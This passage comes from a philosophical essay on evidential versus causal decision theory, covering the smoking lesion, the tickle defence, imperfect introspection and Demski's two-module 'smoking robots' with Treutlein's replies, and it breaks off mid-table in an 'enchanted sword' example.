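EDT now recommends smoking by a margin of 10, the same as CDT. A woman without the urge has a cancer risk of 0.18 whether or not she smokes, so her expected utility is −8 if she smokes and −18 if she abstains, and EDT recommends smoking to her too.

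The urge is bad news, and −72 is worse than the −64 that EDT assigned to smoking when she knew nothing about her urges. But she gets this news before she chooses, and abstaining wouldn't make her less likely to have the lesion. The result would be the same if people with the urge smoked at any other rate between 0 and 1, because the lesion would still be equally common among those who gave in and those who resisted.

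### Imperfect introspection

People can be wrong about what they want. Suppose the woman has only an inner signal of the urge, which is right with probability r. Its errors have nothing to do with the lesion. The urge still influences whether she smokes, at the same rates as before, and the signal has no influence of its own.

Half the population has the urge, so when the signal indicates an urge, the probability that she has one is r. Her act is then further evidence about it. By Bayes's rule,

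P(urge | smoke, signal) = 0.875r / [0.875r + 0.125(1 − r)] = 7r / (1 + 6r)

P(urge | abstain, signal) = 0.125r / [0.125r + 0.875(1 − r)] = r / (7 − 6r).

The cancer risk is 0.82 with the urge and 0.18 without it, a difference of 0.64. The gap in cancer risk between smoking and abstaining is therefore

0.64 × [7r / (1 + 6r) − r / (7 − 6r)] = 0.64 × 48r(1 − r) / [7 + 36r(1 − r)].

Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer a utility of −100, so EDT recommends smoking only if this gap is below 0.10. That requires r(1 − r) to be below about 0.0258. If the signal is right more often than not, r must be above 0.973, which means she has to be right about her own urge roughly 97 per cent of the time.

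| Accuracy of the signal | P(cancer) if she smokes | P(cancer) if she abstains | EU(smoke) | EU(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.26 | −64 | −26 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.54 | −71 | −54 |
| 97% | 0.817 | 0.706 | −71.7 | −70.6 |
| 98% | 0.818 | 0.740 | −71.8 | −74.0 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.82 | −72 | −82 |

At 50 per cent the signal carries no information, so the figures are the same as the original ones. At 90 per cent, which seems like decent self-knowledge, EDT still advises against smoking by a margin of 17.

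The threshold is so high because people whose signal is wrong are heavily overrepresented among abstainers. If a signal that is 97 per cent accurate tells 1,000 people they have the urge, 970 of them have it and 30 don't. About 121 of the 970 abstain, compared with 26 of the 30. Even at this accuracy, then, abstaining raises the probability that the signal was wrong from 3 to 18 per cent.

The 97 per cent threshold depends on these payoffs. She would need an accuracy of about 94 per cent if smoking were worth 20, and about 99.8 per cent if it were worth only 1. The threshold is the same for a woman whose signal indicates no urge, because the example is symmetrical.

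The calculation also assumes that the urge affects her choice in a way the signal doesn't capture. If she decided purely by the signal, her act would give no further evidence about the urge, and EDT would recommend smoking however unreliable the signal was. Poor introspection therefore makes the two theories disagree only when something she can't observe also influences her choice.

### What happens when the agent observes every cause of her choice

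That last point is an instance of a general result about causal graphs. Let A be the act, let Z stand for all its causal parents together, and let z be the values that the agent observes them to have. Suppose that, given z, each act has some chance of occurring. Then for any act a and any outcome o,

P(o | do(a), z) = P(o | a, z).

The proof factors a probability using a causal graph. The graph must include every common cause of its variables, so that the remaining influences on each variable are independent of one another. The probability of a complete assignment of values v is then the product, over all the variables, of the probability of each variable's value given the values of its parents. One of these factors is P(a | z).

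Setting the act to a from outside removes that factor and leaves all the others unchanged. So for every complete assignment v in which the act is a and its parents have the values z,

P(v | do(a)) = P(v) / P(a | z).

Adding up all such assignments in which the outcome is o gives

P(o, z | do(a)) = P(o, a, z) / P(a | z).

Adding up over all outcomes as well gives

P(z | do(a)) = P(a, z) / P(a | z) = P(z),

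as one would expect, since intervening on an act can't change its causes. Dividing the first result by the second,

P(o | do(a), z) = P(o, a, z) / P(a, z) = P(o | a, z),

which was to be proved. The same steps work if the agent also knows other facts that her act doesn't influence.

CDT weights the outcomes by the left-hand side and EDT by the right-hand side. An agent who observes every causal parent of her decision therefore gets the same expected utilities from both theories.

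Once she knows all the parents of her act, only the error term can still affect whether she smokes. This term stands for whatever else affects the act, and it is independent of the other causes. Schwarz explains that interventions rely on such error terms. Learning that she smokes is then no more informative about the lesion than learning that an experimenter made her smoke.

So EDT and CDT can disagree in a coherent case only if there is a hidden cause of choice, meaning a causal parent of the decision that the agent can't observe before deciding. Neal's population has one, because its members don't notice which decision rule they use. The standard smoking story leaves open whether the smoker has one.

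The two theories disagree only if there is a hidden cause and it is connected to the outcome other than through the act. If an unnoticed mood made people smoke but had nothing to do with cancer, both theories would still recommend smoking. The connection must also be strong enough to change the advice. In the example with the inner signal, an accuracy of 98 per cent still leaves a hidden cause, but the theories give the same advice.

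The agent does not need to observe the lesion itself. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, places the tickle on the path between the gene and smoking, where conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the gene. In the urge example, the agent never learns whether she has the lesion, but knowing her urge is enough because the lesion affects her choice through it.

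Vassend, who defends CDT, thinks evidential theorists who argue this way are imitating causal reasoning. On this view, they escape the counterexample by conditioning on confounders, the common causes that make smoking and cancer go together, as anyone doing causal inference would. That description is fair, but an EDT agent doesn't have to identify the confounders, because she conditions on everything she knows, including her craving. The causal theorist can still object that EDT's agreement with CDT depends on how much she happens to know, whereas CDT would let her smoke regardless.

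### Slips between choice and act

Bas van Fraassen tried to restore the disagreement with a case in which people may fail to do what they choose. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, presents it as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. Each knows her own beliefs and desires, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the other's choice. But either may slip and do the opposite of what she chose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. Each prisoner's act is therefore still evidence about the other's act, however well she knows her own mind.

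The lesion that occasionally made people smoke against their own decision had the same structure. To exclude such cases Eells needed a third premise, about slips. Armendt works out a condition that would be enough, which he calls symmetric fallibility. For an agent with given beliefs and desires, it requires that

P(smoke & chose to abstain & lesion) = P(abstain & chose to smoke & lesion),

and the same for people without the lesion. Slips into smoking and slips out of it then cancel in each group, so the number of people with the lesion who smoke equals the number who chose to. If the choices carry no news about the lesion, the acts carry none either.

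This condition is stronger than necessary. In the consistency test, when everyone decided to abstain, the slips were all toward smoking, which violated the condition, but smoking was still no evidence of the lesion. It would be enough for slips to be independent of the lesion among people who made the same choice.

Eells and Sober similarly assumed that the direction of a slip is random with respect to the outcome. Armendt quotes them as arguing that an agent who expects her act to match the correlation, whatever she decides, shouldn't think that standards of rational decision apply to her problem. To the extent that she expects this, a failure of EDT matters less.

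Armendt replies that this excuses EDT only in extreme cases. In the earlier example of such slips, even people with the lesion carried out their decision nine times out of ten. Someone in that position clearly has a decision to make and could use advice about it. Armendt doubts that decision theory can be more or less appropriate to a problem. Even if it can, he says, EDT still fails in problems to which decision theory applies to a considerable degree.

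He is right about the excuse, but evidential theorists can again reply that EDT should compare decisions, not bodily movements. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed gives this reply and describes the options as something like trying to smoke and not smoking. The proof about observed parents supports Ahmed. If A is the choice and the slip comes after it, the agent needs to observe only the causes of the choice, not the causes of the slip.

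### Agents who don't know themselves

Most of the classic criticism targets the second premise. David Lewis (1981) allowed that the defence might protect a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he pointed out that partly rational agents also have choices to make, and that we can ask whether their method of choosing will guide them well. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter criticised the defence further in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983).

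Brian Skyrms argued that even if one grants Eells and Jeffrey their assumptions, their picture of deliberation doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger considers this difficulty more fundamental than doubts about the assumptions.

Lewis's question has a definite answer in the example with the inner signal. If a woman's signal is 90 per cent accurate and indicates an urge, EDT recommends that she abstain. If the signal were 98 per cent accurate, EDT would recommend that she smoke. Yet the signal's accuracy has no effect on the lesion, the cancer or how much she would enjoy the cigarette. CDT recommends smoking at every level of accuracy.

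The evidential advice looks stranger still if she can find out the truth. Suppose that, besides smoking or abstaining at once, she can examine herself carefully, learn for certain whether she has the urge, and then choose. Suppose also that deciding to do this is no evidence about the urge. She knows that she would smoke whichever answer she found, because EDT recommends smoking to people who know they have the urge and to people who know they don't. Her probability of having it is 0.9, so her cancer risk if she looks is 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.756, and the three options are worth

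Abstain now: −54

Examine herself, then smoke: 10 − 75.6 = −65.6

Smoke now: −71.

EDT advises her to abstain without looking, and so to turn down free information that would lead her to smoke whatever it showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 2024 paper by Nielsen with showing that, of the theories in dispute, only CDT respects the value of information.

An evidential theorist can accept these results. On her view, abstaining now is worth more because it is better news, and how much news an act carries depends on what the agent already knows. She can add that the smoking lesion was supposed to be an easy counterexample. The people who agreed that the smoker should smoke were picturing an ordinary smoker, who knows she wants a cigarette. They weren't asked about someone whose choice responds to an urge she may be mistaken about, and they may be less confident about that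 case. But the dominance argument applies to such a person as much as to anyone.

The other way to defend the second premise is to argue, as Horwich does, that someone who didn't know her own utilities couldn't apply the rule. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* rejects this as a confusion between satisfying a rule and calculating with it. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, but not to know what they are or to calculate expected utilities. Similarly, people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Earlier in the book, Ahmed treats beliefs and desires as a summary of a person's preferences, and the axioms for those preferences don't imply that she can tell what her beliefs and desires are.

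Ahmed has a fallback argument that requires less introspection. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining to an agent who knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that she would abstain only for this reason. If she abstains, she learns that she responds to bad news in the way EDT recommends, which has no bearing on whether she has the gene. Abstaining is therefore no evidence about the gene, which contradicts the supposition that smoking is worse news. The argument resembles the consistency test for a population of EDT agents, but a single agent applies it to herself.

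It works only if people with and without the gene have the same reason to abstain. The same commentary on Ahmed describes a case, "Smoking Lesion 2", in which they don't. The gene gives people so strong a desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Everyone without the gene has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene and slightly prefers smoking, but she doesn't know how strong her desire is.

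To check whether this is consistent, suppose smoking is worth 200 to people with the gene and 10 to everyone else, and cancer is worth −100, as before. Suppose also that everyone follows EDT but cannot observe their own utilities, and that, apart from rare slips, everyone with the gene smokes and no one else does. The cancer risk is then about 90 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for abstainers.

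| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 200 − 90 = 110 | −10 |
| Without the gene | 10 − 90 = −80 | −10 |

Under EDT, people with the gene smoke and people without it abstain, as they already did. The correlation therefore survives in a population where everyone follows EDT and has accurate statistics. But people without the gene are worse off for abstaining. Their cancer risk is 10 per cent whatever they do, so they would average 0 if they smoked and average −10 if they abstain. If one of them could tell that smoking was worth only 10 to her, she would know that she lacked the gene, and EDT would permit her to smoke.

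The commentary does not claim that the case is fully coherent. Each person's choice has to depend on how much she values smoking, yet she must be unable to find out how much she values it. It is hard to imagine someone consciously working through the table without noticing whether she has written 200 or 10.

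## The smoking robots: a version with introspection removed

A person who works out an expected utility can see which numbers she is putting into the sum. An engineer could build a machine that can't, and Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs the smoking lesion with robots of this kind. (A steelman is the strongest repaired version of an argument or example that is faulty as usually stated.)

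Demski was looking for a good reason to prefer CDT. He thinks Newcomb's problem counts against it, and the standard smoking case didn't give him a reason to favor it. He still found one idea plausible, which he remembered from an academic paper he could no longer find. On this view, an imperfect agent, unlike an ideal one, often can't condition on every input to its decision. EDT therefore misleads it, and CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that the missing inputs would have screened off. To support this, he needed an example in which agents follow EDT, believe the true statistics and do worse as a result.

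### An agent in two parts

Each robot has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module holds the robot's model of the world, which is a probability distribution if the robot follows EDT, and a probability distribution plus causal beliefs if it follows CDT. The model includes how many robots of each type exist, how often each type smokes and what happens to them, but not the robot's own type.

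The decision module holds the utility function. To score an act, it takes the probabilities from the epistemic module, multiplies them by the utilities and adds up the results. The robot then performs the act with the highest score. Information passes only from the epistemic module to the decision module, so the robot always acts on its utility function without knowing what it is.

The robots are a fairly concrete counterexample to Horwich's claim that nobody could apply a decision rule without knowing her own utilities.

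### Closing the channels

The case works only if a robot can't learn its type before it chooses. It could do so most directly by reading its source code, which contains its utility function, so Demski stipulates that the robots can't read their own code.

A robot could also learn its type by observing its own calculations. Suppose the epistemic module had access to the score that the decision module gives to smoking. It already has the probabilities that went into the score, and with the payoffs below, a smoke-lover's score for smoking is always 11 points higher than another robot's, so a single score would reveal the robot's type. This would be the robots' version of the tickle, and Demski rules it out by denying them any introspection.

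A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* points out two subtler ways a robot could learn its type. Someone who is unsure what she values can imagine an outcome and notice a warm feeling, which is evidence about her values even if she never sees a number. The robots must therefore score imagined outcomes without any such feeling affecting their beliefs. They must also not remember earlier decisions on which the two types would have chosen differently. A robot that remembered buying cigarettes last week, or enjoying one, would have a good idea of its type.

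Finally, the robots have serial numbers, and the hunter who destroys some of them has a list of the numbers that belong to smoke-lovers. A robot can read its own number but not the list, so the number tells it nothing. If the factory had given odd numbers to smoke-lovers and even numbers to the rest, and the robots knew this, the case would collapse. (The list has another purpose. Because the hunter works from it, he doesn't need to watch who smokes, and the robots can't hide by abstaining.)

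With these channels closed, a robot's only evidence about its type is what it does. As a result, Demski notes, a robot following EDT may have an odd motive to avoid acts that would reveal its own utility function.

### The payoffs

The factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because they don't enjoy it and have to pay for something to smoke. Both types value being destroyed at −100. The hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots, whether or not they smoke. Every robot knows all this.

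| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The utility function now takes the place of the lesion. It is a hidden cause of a robot's choice whether to smoke, and it also determines whether the hunter destroys the robot. Smoking itself has no effect on the hunter.

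### What robots that follow EDT do

A smoke-lover that follows EDT assigns these values:

EU(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(destroyed | smoke)

EU(abstain) = −100 × P(destroyed | abstain).

It is indifferent when

P(destroyed | smoke) − P(destroyed | abstain) = 0.10.

It abstains if the difference is larger and smokes if the difference is smaller. The other robots lose 1 by smoking, so they would smoke only if smoking were evidence that lowered the probability of destruction by more than 0.01.

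These conditional probabilities depend on what the robots do. To keep them defined even when no robot wants to smoke, Demski has every robot occasionally act at random. The exploration rate, ε, is the small probability that a robot smokes at random.

Suppose first that all the robots decide to abstain. Both types then smoke at the rate ε, so half of the smokers are smoke-lovers and smoking is no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover assigns −40 to smoking and −50 to abstaining, so it smokes. Universal abstention is therefore unstable, as it was in the consistency test.

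Now suppose that all the smoke-lovers decide to smoke and the others decide to abstain. Then nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers, and almost no abstainers are. Smoking is worth about −90 to a smoke-lover and abstaining about 0, so the smoke-lovers stop smoking, which makes this state unstable too.

The stable state lies between the two. The other robots smoke only when exploring, at the rate ε, and the smoke-lovers smoke at some slightly higher rate kε. With equal numbers of each type, the share of smoke-lovers among smokers is

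P(destroyed | smoke) = k / (k + 1).

Very few robots smoke, so about half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers and P(destroyed | abstain) is about 0.5. For the difference to be 0.10, k / (k + 1) must equal 0.6, which gives k = 1.5.

With 200,000 robots and an exploration rate of 1 per cent, 1,500 of the 100,000 smoke-lovers smoke, and so do 1,000 of the 100,000 others. Smoke-lovers make up 60 per cent of the smokers and 49.9 per cent of the abstainers. A smoke-lover therefore assigns about −50 to both smoking (10 − 60) and abstaining. The others assign −61 to smoking and −50 to abstaining, so they prefer to abstain.

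About 1,000 of the smoke-lovers who smoke are exploring, and only about 500 have chosen to smoke. Demski explains why just 500 in 100,000 choose to smoke, even though the two acts have the same value, by adding a little noise to the calculation of utilities. The rate then corrects itself. If too many smoke-lovers smoke, smoking becomes worse news, and only an unusually large error can make a robot choose it. If too few do, smoking becomes better news, and smaller errors are enough.

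No other stable state is possible with these payoffs. The other robots would deliberately smoke only if smokers were less likely than abstainers to be smoke-lovers. But then every smoke-lover would want to smoke too, so smokers could not be less likely to be smoke-lovers.

### Other mixtures of robots

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* solved the case for any share n of smoke-lovers and confirmed the result with a short simulation. As long as smoking is rare, P(destroyed | abstain) is about n, and the condition for indifference becomes

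kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.10.

Solving for k gives the rate at which smoke-lovers smoke:

ε × [1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)].

This works only if n is below 0.9, since the left-hand side of the condition is a probability and can't exceed 1. If more than 90 per cent of robots are smoke-lovers, even a smoker who is certain to be destroyed faces less than 10 percentage points of extra risk compared with the average robot. Smoke-lovers therefore take up smoking in large numbers. As they do, they leave the group of abstainers, until only 90 per cent of that group are smoke-lovers and the 10-point difference is restored. In the limit of small ε, that requires

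(n − pn) / (1 − pn) = 0.9,

where p is the rate at which smoke-lovers smoke. The solution is p = 10 − 9/n.

| Share of smoke-lovers | Rate at which they smoke under EDT |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25ε |
| 50% | 1.5ε |
| 80% | 2.25ε |
| 89% | about 12ε |
| 95% | about 53% |
| 99% | about 91% |

If 95 per cent of 1,000 robots are smoke-lovers, for instance, 500 of those 950 smoke. The other 450 abstain, as do the 50 robots that don't like smoking, so 450 of the 500 abstainers, or 90 per cent, are destined for the hunter.

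The formula also shows that the case can tolerate quite a lot of leakage through the channels. Suppose again that the types are equally common, but that each robot receives a signal of its type that is right with probability r, with errors independent of everything else. Of the robots whose signal indicates "smoke-lover", a share r are smoke-lovers, so we can treat these robots as a separate population and put r in place of n. If the signal is less than 90 per cent accurate, almost all smoke-lovers still abstain. At 95 per cent, about half of all smoke-lovers smoke, and at 99 per cent about nine in ten do.

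Demski argues in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* that the disagreement between CDT and EDT would disappear if the agent had enough of another kind of self-knowledge, namely knowledge of how likely it is to choose each act.

### Does this answer the charge of ill-posedness?

The robots all follow EDT and know the true statistics of their own population, yet smoking and destruction remain correlated among them because the two types have different tastes. The case therefore doesn't need ordinary smokers to supply the statistics, or a second decision rule as in Neal's population.

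The robot version does meet the objection, but the remaining correlation is just strong enough to make smoke-lovers indifferent. EDT doesn't advise them against smoking, and the few that decide to smoke don't violate EDT. The complaint has to be that EDT values the two acts equally even though smoking is better by 10 for every smoke-lover, and that almost all of them lose the 10 as a result. This is still a serious complaint, but a milder one than the smoking lesion usually supports.

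Ahmed's reply from the discussion of slips, that EDT should compare decisions instead of bodily movements, makes matters worse for the evidential theorist here. Of the 2,500 robots that smoke in the example, 2,000 are only exploring, and the roughly 500 that decided to smoke are all smoke-lovers. A robot that conditions on deciding to smoke would therefore be nearly certain that it is a smoke-lover. It would assign −90 to that decision and about −50 to deciding to abstain, so smoke-lovers would no longer be indifferent and would prefer abstaining by a margin of about 40.

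### Why causal robots end up richer

A robot that follows CDT uses the overall destruction rate of 0.5 for both acts. A smoke-lover therefore assigns 10 − 50 = −40 to smoking and −50 to abstaining, so it smokes. The others assign −51 to smoking and −50 to abstaining, so they abstain. These choices are stable whatever the resulting statistics, because a CDT robot doesn't treat its act as evidence about its type.

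The hunter destroys the smoke-lovers whichever theory they follow. Those that follow CDT smoke first and end with −90, while nearly all of those that follow EDT end with −100. Robots of the other type end with about 0 under both theories. The population average is about −45 under CDT and −50 under EDT.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, which troubles causal theorists in Newcomb's problem, here counts against EDT. The objection has to compare decision rules rather than acts. Among causal robots, those that smoke average −90 and those that abstain average 0, but that gap comes from the hunter's list and would exist even if no robot had ever smoked. A robot's decision rule doesn't affect whether it is on the list, so comparing rules is fair.

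Evidential theorists also cannot use the excuse that causal theorists give in Newcomb's problem, that the set-up rewards irrationality. The hunter ignores how robots choose and treats evidential and causal smoke-lovers the same way.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some defenders of EDT would accept that it goes wrong when an agent chooses in the middle of a problem, and would have the agent choose a policy at the beginning instead. Demski calls a decision theory used this way "updateless". An updateless EDT agent applies EDT once, as soon as it comes into existence, to choose a policy for every situation it may meet, and then follows that policy.

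This manoeuvre also answers XOR blackmail, which Demski had regarded as the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money. He truthfully explains that he would send it only if exactly one of two things were true: her house has termites, or she will pay. Once she has the letter, she pays if she follows EDT, because paying would be strong evidence that her house has no termites, and refuses if she follows CDT, because paying won't remove any termites. But if she had used EDT to choose a policy before any letter arrived, termites would have been equally likely whether her policy was to pay or to refuse. A policy of paying would only have cost her money, so she also refuses under updateless EDT.

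If every apparent advantage of CDT disappeared like this, nobody would need causal notions to choose well. Demski found that possibility plausible and designed the robots partly to test it.

He argues that updatelessness doesn't help the robots. It helps the homeowner because she can evaluate policies as if she hadn't read the letter. The robots' trouble comes from something they have never learned, so setting aside what they have learned doesn't help. Even a robot that chooses a policy in its first moment already has a utility function and uses it to score policies. Adopting a policy of smoking is therefore evidence that it is a smoke-lover, just as smoking would be.

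Suppose the robots' designer cares about how well each robot does by its own utility function, and has to install the same decision theory in all of them. Unlike a robot's choice, hers is no evidence about any robot's type, since half of them will be smoke-lovers whatever she installs. Even if she follows EDT herself, she will install CDT, because it gives an average of −45 rather than −50. No robot can take her point of view, because no robot exists before it has a utility function.

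### Robots that consult their own utility function

A commenter objected that Demski's claim depends on what counts as a policy. The claim holds if a robot must choose a self-contained program. But if the robot may choose a program that can later consult its true utility function, the commenter thought there would be an equilibrium in which both types turn themselves into CDT agents. He admitted there would also be bad equilibria, in which the smoke-lovers switch to CDT only some of the time and the other robots keep EDT.

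The reply was that the good equilibrium doesn't exist, because robots that dislike smoking would see a reason not to switch. Such a robot doesn't know its own type, so for all it knows, the new program will read its utility function, find that the robot is a smoke-lover, and smoke. That would be a waste by the robot's present utilities.

The payoffs bear this out. Suppose at first that switching is no evidence about a robot's type. With probability 0.5 the robot is a smoke-lover, in which case the new program smokes and the hunter destroys it. Otherwise the program abstains and the robot survives. The two types value the switch as follows:

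Smoke-lover: 0.5 × (10 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = −45

Other robot: 0.5 × (−1 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5.

A program that always abstains is worth −50 to both kinds of robot. The smoke-lovers therefore want to switch and the others don't, which makes switching evidence of being a smoke-lover. Once smoke-lovers make up five-ninths of the robots that switch, a smoke-lover also values switching at −50 and is indifferent. If the others switch only by exploring, at the rate ε, the smoke-lovers reach this point when they switch at a rate of 1.25ε, so the robots are in the same trap as before with slightly different numbers.

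A robot that dislikes smoking might prefer to write its utilities into the new program by hand, but its choice of what to write would again be evidence about its own utility function. The commenter conceded this and added that things become even stranger if a robot doesn't commit itself permanently, because it can't trust what it will do later.

### Treutlein's objection

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein doubts that the case is decisive against EDT. He also questions Demski's diagnosis. EDT can't take account of facts that an agent can't condition on, but he doesn't see why that is a fault in itself. He thinks the problem is how the robots calculate expected utility.

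Written out in full, an evidential smoke-lover's calculation at the equilibrium is

EU(smoke) = P(smoke-lover | smoke) × (−90) + P(other | smoke) × 10

= 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50.

The second term multiplies the probability that the robot is *not* a smoke-lover by the pleasure that only a smoke-lover gets from smoking. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so no robot gets that +10 and survives, yet this outcome is given a weight of 40 per cent. The calculation uses a smoke-lover's utilities, as if the robot's type were known, even though its probabilities treat the type as unknown.

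Treutlein thinks that an agent who doesn't know its utility function should be equally ignorant in both places. It should use a smoke-lover's utilities for the possibility that it is a smoke-lover, and another robot's utilities for the possibility that it isn't:

EU(a) = P(smoke-lover | a) × U₁(a, destroyed) + P(other | a) × U₂(a, not destroyed).

Here U₁ is the smoke-lovers' utility function and U₂ is the others'. Both types of robot now do the same sum with the same numbers, so they make the same choice. The act reveals nothing about a robot's type, and the probabilities stay at 0.5 whatever it does:

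Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

Abstain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, by a margin of 4.5. In general, both recommend smoking if more than one robot in eleven is a smoke-lover and abstaining if fewer are. They no longer disagree because a robot's utility function is no longer a hidden cause of its choice.

The same mismatch led to the wrong result for the program that consults the true utility function. A robot that disliked smoking refused to switch because it counted smoking as a loss of 1 even in the case where it was a smoke-lover and would have enjoyed it. When the utilities match, switching is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45 to both types. Every robot would then switch, as the commenter originally supposed.

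This objection is strong because EDT and CDT are both theories about an agent with one set of beliefs and one set of desires. It isn't clear that either was meant for a machine that calculates with specific desires while its beliefs leave open what those desires are. But the robots' actual results make the objection less straightforward.

| How the robots calculate | Smoke-lovers | Others | Average |
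|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, own utilities | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| CDT, own utilities | −90 | 0 | −45 |
| Either theory, averaged utilities | −90 | −1 | −45.5 |

These figures ignore exploration. The consistent robots do slightly worse than the causal robots with the mismatch. Averaging makes them ignore correct information in their decision modules, so robots that dislike smoking now smoke and are worse off for it. CDT's calculation gives weight to the same impossible outcome as EDT's, but the error does no harm here because smoking is 10 better for a smoke-lover in every column of the table.

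Averaging also needs something that the original robots could do without, which is a common scale for the two utility functions. Multiplying all the utilities in a function by 20 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But if one does this to U₂, smoking costs the other robots 20 instead of 1, and the averages become

Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−20) = −55

Abstain: −50.

The consistent robots now abstain, although neither type's preferences have changed. We can avoid this by stipulating that both types dread destruction equally, as Demski's use of −100 for both suggests. But that adds an assumption about how to compare different robots' desires, which robots that act on their own utilities don't need.

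So Treutlein's formula describes a different agent whose choices no longer depend on what it wants. This does not refute Demski's case, since an engineer could build the two-module robot, and it would do badly using EDT. But the difference makes it harder to tell which theory is at fault, because part of the fault is in how the robot combines its beliefs with its desires.

### A badly designed agent

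Demski largely accepts this. He calls his robot "simply a bad agent design" and says he would like an example without that defect but doesn't have one. Treutlein replies that he would like to find one too. Demski defends the robots as a toy example of what happens when an agent is ignorant of an important input to its own decisions. He also thinks they are a reasonable model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values, though this leaves open how closely real agents resemble them.

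An engineer who discovered that her smoke-lovers were each missing out on 10 could either replace EDT with CDT or connect the modules so that each robot knew its own utility function. After the second repair, a smoke-lover using EDT would know that the hunter was coming whatever it did, so it would assign −90 to smoking and −100 to abstaining. It would smoke, the others would abstain, and the average would be −45, the same as under CDT. Demski allows that the right lesson may be to avoid ignorance of one's utilities, not to adopt CDT.

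The argument for CDT would be much stronger if some kinds of self-ignorance were harder to remove. Demski hoped that someone could then prove that CDT does better than EDT whenever an agent can't condition on all the inputs to its decision, perhaps with a proof that even an EDT agent would accept. But Treutlein's comment also gave new payoffs for the same two-module robots, and with these CDT appears to do worse than EDT.

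## Cases of the same ignorance in which causal decision theory does worse

Treutlein changed only the robots' preferences, keeping their two modules, the even split between the types, and the hunter with his list. The robots no longer care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoke-lovers still enjoy smoking, which is worth +10 to them, but it later makes them terribly sick, which is worth −100. A smoke-lover therefore wants to smoke only if the hunter will destroy it before it gets sick. The other robots hate smoking whatever happens.

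| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter does destroy every smoke-lover, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking and never get sick. A smoke-lover that knew its type would smoke. One that follows CDT and doesn't know its type uses the overall destruction rate of 0.5:

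EU(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

EU(abstain) = 0.

It abstains and misses the 10. If a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth

10n − 90(1 − n) = 100n − 90,

which is above zero only if n is above 0.9. Even when 80 per cent of the robots are smoke-lovers, CDT assigns −10 to smoking.

A worse sickness would raise the threshold. If a smoke-lover that smoked and survived would end up at −L, it smokes under CDT only if 10n is greater than L(1 − n). When 99 per cent of the robots are smoke-lovers, it does not smoke if L is above 990. Treutlein suspects that some payoffs will lead to the wrong choice under CDT in this way unless the robot is certain from the start that it is a smoke-lover.

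A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons differently. The other robots assign −100 to smoking whatever probabilities they use, so none of them would choose it. A robot that chooses to smoke must therefore be a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it:

EU(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10.

The smoke-lovers smoke and get 10 each, and the others abstain. The population averages 5 instead of 0, so the designer who installed CDT in the original robots would install EDT in these.

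Treutlein points out that CDT's mistake, if it is one, doesn't come from a faulty causal graph. The graph is the same as in Demski's version, where smoking was better for a smoke-lover in both columns of the table. The dominance argument no longer applies because smoking is now better in one column and much worse in the other. Whether a smoke-lover should smoke therefore depends on how likely each column is, and the two theories disagree about that.

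### Two stable states under EDT

The comparison is less favourable to EDT once the robots explore. Suppose there are 100,000 robots of each type and 1 per cent of each type smoke at random. If the smoke-lovers also choose to smoke, the smokers consist of 100,000 smoke-lovers and 1,000 others. A smoker is then 99 per cent likely to be a smoke-lover, so smoking is worth about 9 and the smoke-lovers keep smoking.

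If the smoke-lovers all decide to abstain, however, only the explorers smoke, and half of those are smoke-lovers. Smoking is then worth −40 even under EDT, so the smoke-lovers keep abstaining. The threshold is reached when smoke-lovers smoke nine times as often as the other robots, which makes them 90 per cent of smokers. Above that rate more of them take up smoking, and below it they stop. Because more smoking now raises the value of smoking under EDT, the rate doesn't correct itself as it did in the original case, and the final rate depends on the starting one.

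Treutlein's calculation avoids the bad state because it covers only robots that *choose* to smoke, which excludes those that smoke at random. It still holds if there is a little noise in the utility calculations. An error of more than 40 would make a smoke-lover choose to smoke, but another robot would need an error of more than 100, so nearly all the robots that smoke by miscalculation are smoke-lovers too. Ahmed's proposal that EDT should compare decisions hurt the smoke-lovers under Demski's payoffs, but it helps them under Treutlein's.

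### The enchanted sword

A commenter replied to Treutlein that CDT gets the case right, and retold the case to make this easier to see. In the retelling, a kingdom contains good people and evil people, who can't tell which they are. A magical sword guides a good wielder to heroic deeds, but makes an evil one itch for the rest of his life. Good people value the heroism at 10, and evil people don't care about it. Everyone values the itching at −100.

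| | If I am good | If I am evil |
|---|---|---|
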